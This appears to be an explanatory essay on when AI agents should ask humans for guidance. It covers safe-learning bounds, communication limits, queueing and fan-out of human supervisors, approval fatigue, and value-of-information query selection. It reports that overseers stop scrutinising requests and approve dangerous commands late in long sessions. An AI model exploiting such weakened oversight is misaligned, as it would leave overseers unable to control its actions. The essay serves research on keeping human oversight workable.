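The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The number of queries should also be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, so that the agent asks at a smaller and smaller share of its steps. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but low regret is worth little if the mentor is careless.

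To learn from an answer, the agent needs some link between one situation and the next. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in situation x and copying what the mentor did in situation x′. The right side is the distance between the situations multiplied by a constant L. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as asking again. The mentor may still act differently in two similar situations, but only if either action would be nearly as safe in both.

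Value concepts put some strain on this assumption. Two patients may be alike except that one signed her refusal and the other didn't get round to it. If the signature is decisive, the system's description has to place them far apart. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), discusses a similar case. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat them as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need the whole description, only a measure of how far the present situation is from the relevant earlier ones, but that measure has to be right. A system that hasn't learned that confusion weakens a yes will treat a confused patient's yes in the evening as close to her yes that morning, and won't ask.

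### Why some rules can't be learned cheaply

Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization alone is not enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe if its number of queries grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, the agent's expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one. The result holds even if the situations arrive at random and the agent knows all of them, and the constant L, in advance.

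In the proof, situations lie on a line from 0 to 1 that is divided into f equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and which one is independent of the other sections, so answers don't carry over between sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. An agent that has not asked in a section can only guess there, and it will be wrong about half the time.

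The difficult part is choosing f. Take a million steps, L = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 questions.

- With 100 sections, the agent can ask once in each and then make no mistakes.
- With 10,000 sections, it can ask in at most a tenth of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.
- With a million sections, it guesses almost everywhere, but the average risk of a wrong guess falls to 1 in 4 million, and it avoids catastrophe about 88% of the time.

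The agent does worst when there are far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps. If the number of questions grows sublinearly with the number of steps, some number of sections always meets both conditions in a long enough run, so asking somewhat more often does not avoid the problem.

Like the mixed cases, each section needs its own answer. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible mentor. It does not depend on anyone's judgments being as random as coin flips, and nobody has reason to believe that a physician's are. A designer who wants the system to ask less and less has to assume that the mentor's judgments follow some pattern.

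### What a learnable rule costs

Plaut and colleagues then add such an assumption by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a class of rules that the agent knows and that is simple in a technical sense. One measure of simplicity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. With ten signs of a patient's wishes, the VC dimension is 1,022 if any rule for the mixed cases is possible, but only 3 if exactly one sign decides.

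A finite VC dimension is enough if no situation comes up far more often than it would under an even spread. A number σ measures this spread and is smaller when the situations are more concentrated. If an opponent may choose the situations freely, the Littlestone dimension must be finite instead, which limits the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. Under the same assumptions, agents can already learn in settings where no mistake is fatal, and with a mentor and local generalization they can also learn where some mistakes are fatal.

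The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. The agent asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer. At each step it picks a rule according to the weights, then looks for an earlier case in which the mentor took the action that rule recommends. If the nearest such case is too far from the current situation, the agent asks the mentor before acting. The weighting keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each mistake minor, because the agent acts alone only where the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation.

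Let n be the number of dimensions in the description of a situation, d the VC or Littlestone dimension, and "diameter" the greatest distance between any two situations that the agent meets. The expected number of queries is then at most a constant times

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ)·log T + diameter^n).

The exponent is always below 1, so the number of queries grows sublinearly, but the exponent comes very close to 1 as n grows. For a million steps, or a hundred days at the care system's 10,000 decisions a day, the first factor is about 100,000 for n = 1, 251,000 for n = 2 and 720,000 for n = 10. As a share of all steps, this factor shrinks very slowly. With one dimension it falls to 1% after 10¹² steps, which would take the care system about 270,000 years. With ten dimensions it takes 10⁸⁴ steps.

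The diameter matters because the agent must, in effect, cover the space of situations with answered cases. Covering a line twice as long takes twice as many cases, and a square with sides twice as long takes four times as many. In n dimensions, doubling the diameter multiplies its term by 2^n, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions. An agent enlarges the diameter when it finds stranger plans or when its own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations.

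These figures all come from an upper bound with an unknown constant, so they are not predictions, and they don't prove that a ten-dimensional problem needs 720,000 answers. The algorithm may ask far less often than the bound allows. If the constant is large, the bound could exceed T, which would make it uninformative because the agent can't ask more than once per step. The bound does guarantee that the share of steps on which the agent asks eventually falls, but in many dimensions that guarantee is too weak to help plan a physician's week.

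The fixed policy is also a strong assumption, because it requires the mentor to always give the same answer in the same situation. If the split has left the physician as unsure as the machine, the physician may have no such policy.

### Actions that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only task is to avoid catastrophe. A care system also has to do some good, and its actions determine which situations it will meet later. The 2025 sequel covers this case. Its example of the danger is an agent that faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which by trying them, because nothing it does later can make up for the wrong choice.

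Many earlier guarantees for such settings compare the agent with a good policy placed in whatever situation the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent that has already ruined everything counts as successful, since no policy could do better from there. The sequel avoids this by starting the mentor and the agent from the same point, running each separately for T steps, and comparing their total rewards.

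The proof divides the difference between those totals into two parts. One is the harm from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, assuming the agent acts there as the mentor would. The other is the harm from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent did reach. The proof shows that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both parts small. Under the same kinds of assumption as before, the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking both approach zero. The agent needs no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment, but it must still know the class of rules that the mentor's policy belongs to.

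The new algorithm also has a better query bound, with the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2). This applies to the original problem as well as the extended one. For a million steps, the factors compare as follows, again without constants:

| Dimensions (n) | Query factor, 2024 | Query factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

The reduction slightly weakens the safety guarantee. On the original problem, the regret bound now shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), a little more slowly than the earlier T^(−1/(2n+1)).

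Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It relies on a perfect measure of distance between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. They also suggest a way to reduce the number of queries. Their agent starts with no examples, so it has to cover the whole space by asking, but an initial set of recorded decisions could cover much of it. The care system would have years of records about sedatives and mealtimes, which should spare the staff most of the routine questions. The records contain nothing about the infusion, so the remaining questions would be mainly difficult ones.

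### Agreeing on many objectives

A mentor with a single policy is another simplification. The daughter, the physician and the night nurse may start from different beliefs, and they want more from the system than respect for the patient's wishes. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how much communication several parties need to agree on several objectives.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own beliefs about which state is true, exchange messages, and update those beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are ideally rational, have unlimited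 computing power, and receive each other's messages without noise.

Even then, there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, where a bit is the information in one answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. Nayebi (2025), an earlier and fuller version, proves this with separate tasks that do not overlap, so that bits spent on one are no help with another. This is the same independence that made 1,022 questions necessary for ten signs. If each mixed case of k features is an objective of its own, then M = 2^k − 2, and going from four features to ten multiplies the bound by 73.

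The bound is less demanding in other respects. It grows only in proportion to M, so a list of twenty objectives is manageable. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. The factor N² appears because every pair of agents has to agree, but a care home may only need the system to agree with each person who instructs it. The bits also don't all have to come from new questions. A system that has learned from a lot of human writing may already have many of them before anyone at the home instructs it.

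Nayebi obtains a larger bound for agents that change their minds gradually, so that each bit shifts the likelihoods by no more than a constant factor. These agents must also work towards shared starting beliefs by one particular procedure, and their initial knowledge must fit together in a certain way. Under those conditions the bound becomes

M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. Ten yes-or-no signs can form 1,024 states, so D can be large for quite a small problem. But if the parties begin with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the extra term vanishes. A physician who has worked with the family for years may therefore need much less explanation than a stranger, even about a treatment that is new to both.

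Rare cases cause a different problem for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi shows that when such agents learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, some pairs need a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to 1/ν. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something that happens once in 10,000 cases, they will need roughly 10,000 samples before the difference is likely to appear. In the worst examples, the beliefs differ by so little that the required number grows exponentially with D. Random spot checks are a poor way to discover that the daughter and the system understand "refusal" differently, because the two will agree about nearly every day.

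These statements all concern the hardest cases. Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always reach agreement within a number of messages on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). He advises agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating testing on the situations where an error would be most dangerous. For the care system, that would mean asking about irreversible treatments before asking about mealtimes. Keeping the list short is harder, because a split can lengthen it even when nobody has added a goal. The family gave the system one instruction about her wishes, but because of the infusion they had to say how much each of the four signs should count.

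## How many questions people can answer

When a value concept splits, a person has to answer the questions that result, and can answer only so many in a day. If ten agents each raise 3 questions an hour and one person answers 20 an hour, the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 questions are waiting, which would take that person another four hours to answer even if no new ones arrived.

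Queues also form when the person can keep up on average, because questions come in clumps and some take longer than others. In the standard single-server queue, where both arrivals and answering times are random, the mean time from asking a question to getting the answer is

W = 1/(μ − λ),

where λ is the number of questions that arrive per hour and μ is the number the person can answer per hour. With μ = 20, the mean time is half an hour at 18 arrivals an hour and two hours at 19.5. So 8% more questions make everyone wait four times as long.

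| Agents, each raising 3 questions an hour | Share of the person's time | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 5.5 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 7 | more than 100% | grows without limit |

Making agents faster has the same effect as adding more of them. Three agents working twice as fast ask as many questions an hour as six at the original speed. If an upgrade makes six agents 20% faster, they ask 21.6 questions an hour, which is more than the person can answer, so the backlog keeps growing.

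The care system's questions take longer to answer, at half an hour each, so the physician can answer two an hour. If ten splits a day all arrive during an eight-hour shift, the mean time to an answer is 80 minutes. With fifteen a day it is eight working hours, counting the backlog carried over between shifts, and with sixteen it grows without limit. Delays are worse when questions arrive together. If the system changes its categories and raises ten queries at once, the last answer comes after five hours, even if nothing else comes up that day.

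The formula assumes that questions keep coming at the same rate however long the backlog gets. But an agent that stops work when it asks a question can't ask another until it gets an answer. If ten such agents each work for an average of 20 minutes between questions, the same kind of calculation gives a mean time to an answer of about 12 minutes. The queue stays short because the agents are idle 38% of the time. That may be a small loss for a coding agent, but the patients still need care while the agent waits.

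### Fan-out

Robotics researchers met this problem well before language models could act as agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run while its operator ignores it. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the formula

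fan-out = NT/IT + 1,

where NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time, the time a person needs to get the robot working properly again. An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 7.7. This is slightly more than the table suggests, because here an agent raises no new questions while the person is dealing with it.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a similar ratio, the time a robot stays active divided by the interaction time. A car needs steering almost all the time it moves, so nobody can drive two. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many. According to the paper, the simple ratio misleads because interaction time includes deciding which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, and both take longer when there are more robots. If this stretches the 3 minutes in the example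 to 5, fan-out drops from 7.7 to 5.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a vehicle waits for attention:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

The waiting time WT is the time a problem spends in the queue plus the time before the operator notices it. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones, with one of four levels of automated support. Queueing accounted for a mean of 35 seconds of waiting, and unnoticed problems accounted for a mean of 264 seconds. Including both reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of support. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. With three people at each level, these percentages are rough, but unnoticed problems clearly accounted for most of the waiting.

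A care system that asks questions avoids some of this, since staff can see from a query that there is a problem. But if the system fails to recognise a split, it raises no query, and a nurse or a relative has to notice. That is hard for someone who spends the whole shift answering queries. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. For someone who can answer 20 questions an hour, that means a limit of 14, or four agents instead of six.

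More recent work finds that fan-out can overestimate or underestimate how many robots one operator can manage. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common formulas on people and found that both overestimate. In their own model, the achieved fan-out falls as the gap widens between how long a robot can run unaided and how long its operator thinks it can. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation to show that the largest manageable team is never smaller than the fan-out estimate and can be larger, depending partly on which robot the operator attends to first. These results are compatible because a good schedule raises the number of robots that a tireless operator could manage, and real operators manage fewer than that.

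### How many agents people supervise now

Most users of AI agents have no queue of agents waiting for answers, because they run one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of use of OpenAI's agent Codex in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside the company never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, 10.7% ran one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

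*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read what their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of session delays come from agents waiting for human input.

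Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It may not, because an idle agent costs little. A more useful figure for query burden would be how long an urgent question waits behind trivial ones, which an average over all delays can't show.

### Searching, working or asking

Some questions don't need to reach a person because the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how several agents should share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can either search the records for that information or do part of the task that doesn't need it. It can also submit a question. The person is available in each period with probability a and, when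 available, answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching or working after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the information before the person answers.

In the care example, the agent could search the patient's old letters for her reasons for signing the refusal. It could also update her medication list, which it has to do whatever happens with the infusion, or ask the daughter.

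Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 2% after five. Each unfinished task incurs a penalty for every period of delay, and searching, submitting a question and using the person's time to answer it each carry a separate penalty. The aim is to minimize the expected total.

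Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent reason to ask a person sooner, even though it could do that work first. In one of their examples, a search costs 0.1, and a period of delay, a submission and an answer cost 1 each. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, a single search will find it. For an agent with nothing else to do, searching first has an expected cost of 3.10, against 3.30 for asking at once. If the agent also has one period of other work, asking at once costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.60, because the agent can do its other work while the person answers, whereas a search would delay that work by a period. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the total cost is still lower. A system that asks more often is therefore not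 necessarily making worse use of people's time.

Wang and colleagues show with three tasks that choosing the highest-scoring task does not always identify the question a person should answer first, whatever the scoring formula, if each task's score depends only on its own urgency and its own chance of a successful search.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
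|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

In this example, the person is always available and each search adds little to the total cost. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.135. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65. While the person answers B, A's agent searches and will probably succeed, which leaves the person free to answer C in the next period. Starting with A would probably leave both B and C in the queue. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed from each task alone cannot rank them correctly in both.

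An exact solution for many tasks is impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each one. Wang and colleagues therefore solve only small problems exactly. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i when it has a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The difference,

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ,

is the price of sharing. Suppose that two tasks cost 4 and 1 for each period of delay, that neither has anything left to search or do, and that the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of a whole set of tasks by adding up all the single costs and all the pairwise prices. In each period it chooses the combination of actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

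This method is optimal when no more than two tasks still lack information. When every answer has to come from the person, it costs at most twice the minimum. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, its cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

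A simpler policy, which weighs searching against asking for each task and ignores the sharing, achieves most of that saving. It was only 1.24% above the minimum on average, although its worst case was 21%. The pairwise policy helps more when many tasks compete. Compared with the simpler policy, it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on language-model agents that had to choose suppliers for a purchase, and all 640 choices were correct. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% on average, though the saving varied widely across the ten cases.

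The model assumes that every answer is correct, and the supplier experiment replaced the person with a script that always returned the right answer. The model also assumes that an answer settles only the task it was about, so it doesn't account for answers that also settle similar cases. For a new split like the one over the infusion, the records may not contain the answer. If no search can succeed and the agents have no other work, the best rule is to take the most urgent question first. Good coordination then reduces the harm from waiting, but the person still has to answer every question.

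### What agents ask about in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best field data on how often agents ask for clarification, drawn from about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but Anthropic describes that increase as slight in another post. As tasks became harder, the agent started more of the exchanges itself, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

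New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They apparently stop checking every action and watch for trouble instead. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents may therefore need less help with each task, but the load on people also depends on how many tasks they hand over.

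The most common reasons why Claude Code stopped were these:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these questions concern tasks rather than values. A third of the stops were for test results or access. A choice between approaches could involve what the user cares about, but in software it is more likely to be technical. A vague request probably lacks a detail more often than it contains a word like "consent" whose meaning has split. Claude sorted the reasons into groups, and Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. We therefore can't use the data to estimate how often value concepts split in real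 use. The data do show that a value query has to compete with other requests for a person's attention. For example, a physician would receive a care system's question about an old refusal alongside requests for passwords and test results.

### Tired and routine answers

The queue formula counts an answer as finished even if nobody thought about it, so people can clear a long queue by thinking less about each question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

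Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

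The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. A physician deciding about a patient would surely take more care than someone approving commands in a test. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end. Supervising agents is also tiring. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally fried from following several fast-moving agents at once.

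The form of the question also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Plans may contain more to object to, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. Still, it is a reason for the care system to focus the daughter's attention on the most valuable questions, and to ask her once how much weight the signed refusal should have instead of asking her to approve each appointment that depends on it.

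Careless answers do more damage when the system learns from them. If a tired physician approves something without reading it, an agent like the one in Plaut and colleagues' model will treat the approval as a precedent for other patients. The halving method is also vulnerable to careless answers. It needs four answers for ten signs, and if each is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 89%, but requires twelve answers instead of four. It also works only if the mistakes are independent, and they aren't when the same exhausted person answers all three times.

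### More people to ask

Waits fall quickly when a second person helps answer questions. If ten agents raise 30 questions an hour and two people answer 20 an hour each from a shared queue, the mean time to an answer is about 7 minutes. If each person instead takes the questions of five agents, the mean is 12 minutes, because one person is sometimes idle while the other has a backlog. But a shared queue works only if either person can answer any question. That is easy to arrange for file access requests, but the patient's daughter can't answer for the families of the other 399 patients.

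This helps in one respect, because every patient brings her own relatives, so the number of people available to answer grows with the number of patients. If each patient produces one unsettled split a month, each family gets one query a month and has plenty of time to think about it. But the families can't settle the medical side of a question and will need the physician to explain it. If that takes half an hour each time, the physician is no better off than before.

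Disagreement uses up much of the extra capacity. At 3 minutes each, 30 questions an hour take 90 minutes of work, or one and a half people. Having two people answer every question doubles this to 180 minutes. If they disagree on one question in five and both spend 15 minutes resolving each disagreement, the six conversations add another 180 minutes. The 30 questions then require six people full time, assuming the conversations succeed. A short talk can fix a disagreement if one person has misread the case, but it may not if the daughter gives more weight to her mother's signature and the physician gives more to what her mother says now. A third person could break the tie, but that would only show which view has more support among three people.

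Adding people is even more of a problem if the aim is for everyone to share the same understanding. Going from one person to four, with one system in both cases, multiplies Nayebi's lower bound on communication by about six. A home could avoid much of that communication by naming one person to decide for each patient, as the law often does with surrogates, but it would again have only one person to answer questions about each case.

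New respondents also need training. Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant 90 to 120 minutes of training for two half-hour test sessions. Someone who answers for a patient has to learn her history, her family and what she was like before the illness. If that takes a new physician two hours and there is one half-hour query a month about the patient, the physician will need four months to spend as much time answering as learning. This is worthwhile for someone who stays for years. It makes little sense for an agency doctor covering a weekend, which is when a home is most likely to be short of people who know the patient.

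## Asking only the questions worth most

If people can't answer every question, the care system should ask the ones whose answers would improve its decisions most. The value of information measures this improvement as the expected gain from hearing an answer before acting. The concept goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for agents built on language models. Let p(e) be the probability that extension e is the right one, and U(e, a) the payoff of action a if it is. Acting now is worth

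V(p) = the highest value of Σ p(e)·U(e, a) that any action a achieves.

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the probabilities from p to p_y. The question is therefore worth

VoI(q) = Σ P(y)·V(p_y) − V(p).

The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, where c is the burden of asking, if that difference is above zero. Otherwise it acts without asking. The burden includes the person's time and any harm from waiting. When several agents compete for one person's attention, it should also include the delay to the other agents' questions.

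For the infusion, suppose the system considers two extensions of "her wishes". Under extension A, the phrase means what she would choose today if she were well informed, and under B it means what she signed. The payoffs are invented.

| Action | Payoff if A is right (probability 0.7) | Payoff if B is right (probability 0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: give the infusion | 10 | −20 | 1 |
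| b: withhold it | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |

If the system has to act now, it should withhold the infusion, which has an expected value of 2.4, even though A is more likely. If the daughter can first tell it which extension is right, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so her answer is worth 7. The whole gain comes from cases where she says A, because under B the system would have withheld the infusion anyway.

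An unreliable answer is worth less. If the daughter is right 90% of the time under either extension, her answer is worth about 5.5, and at 75% it is worth about 3.2. At 54% it is worth nothing, because the system should withhold the infusion whatever she says. An answer from a physician who approves everything is also worth nothing, because it would be the same under both extensions.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't have negative value to an ideal agent, because the agent could always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof based on Howard's work. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and has the same actions available after hearing the answer.

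### Value and uncertainty

Suppose the system also doesn't know whether the patient would like music in the afternoon. She says yes, but she often leaves the room when it starts. The two readings of her wishes are equally likely. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting now is worth 0.5 on average and acting after an answer is worth 1, so the answer is worth 0.5.

The system is more uncertain about the music than about the infusion. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, which is 1 bit for even odds and 0.88 bits for odds of 0.7 to 0.3. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from hearing an answer. A system that chose questions by information gain would ask about the music first, although the answer about the infusion is worth 14 times as much. If an answer had to be worth more than 1 to justify the question, a system that chose by the value of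 information would ask only about the infusion.

Information gain also doesn't account for whether a decision depends on the answer. The system may give equal odds to her having signed the refusal in the morning or the afternoon. Asking her would then gain a full bit of information, but the answer wouldn't change how the system treats her. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals the value of information when the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the truth, so an agent that uses it chooses questions as if its only aim were to be sure of the truth.

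Researchers who train agents from human preferences have relied heavily on choosing the queries expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes this as the state-of-the-art method, but also cites earlier work showing that it can be the wrong objective. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an agent can waste queries by trying only to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. That uncertainty matters only if it affects which policy is best and the policies in contention would differ noticeably in reward.

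If the weights in Armstrong's measure of splintering are scaled to add up to 1, the measure equals the value of an answer that identifies the right candidate with certainty. No question about the split can be worth more than that, so a system that calculates the measure to detect a split also has an upper limit on the value of asking about it.

### Active Inverse Reward Design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the methods that choose queries by information gain. The paper illustrates a common mistake in designing rewards with the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy her flights. She tells it to prefer cheap flights, adds a penalty for stops after it chooses a flight with a stopover, and is satisfied when it then picks a $7 nonstop flight. She never thinks of overnight flights because the assistant has never wrongly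 picked one, and the next time it buys her an overnight flight.

An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the goal itself. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward w if w led to good behaviour in the situations she tested:

P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β · the expected true reward r* of the behaviour that w produces).

Here r* is what she really wants, and β measures how reliably she picks a good reward. But her final choice reveals only which behaviour she likes best in those situations. It contains no information about whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight to a more expensive daytime one.

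Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the system offer Alice a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. One query gives her two reward functions that ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 nonstop flight, but it isn't on offer. Her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight. Leaving out her favourite lets the system learn how she ranks the alternatives.

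To choose a query, the system estimates the uncertainty in Alice's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if r* were known. The subtraction removes questions that Alice would answer at random because she finds the options equally good. Her answers to those questions are hard to predict but give no information about r*. Comparing all possible sets of options would take too long, so the system builds each query one option at a time, adding whichever option raises the expected information gain most.

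In a second kind of query, the system fixes most feature weights and asks Alice to set one or a few others. The care system could tell the daughter how much weight a patient's present words, informed judgment and behaviour carry, then ask her how much the signed refusal should count.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-shopping task and a navigation task, with up to a million candidate rewards and 20 queries per run. They measured regret, the reward lost in new environments because the system still misunderstood the goal. After as few as five answers, small queries led to less regret than the older method even when chosen at random, and actively chosen ones did much better than random ones. Building a query by adding one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries. A program simulated Alice, so the results don't show how well real people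 would answer.

Information gain worked well on these tasks, in which the system had to learn one set of preferences and apply it to many similar choices, so it could expect to use most of what it learned. Decisions in a care home vary more. A system that learned everyone's taste in music before asking about refusals of treatment would be reducing its uncertainty in the wrong order.

### Letting a language model do the calculation

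The care system can't write down every possible meaning of "her wishes" with a payoff for each action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), has a language model estimate these things in words, without further training. At each turn of a conversation, it takes these steps:

1. The model lists a few hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each for how well it fits the conversation so far. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
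2. It drafts several questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it imagines how a user with that intention would reply, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its next action would be.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

One test used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent had to do tasks such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences had served as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

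The examples account for part of this success. Without them, REVOIR satisfied only 50% to 52% of the preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. Knowing how other people's preferences tend to go together added about seven percentage points.

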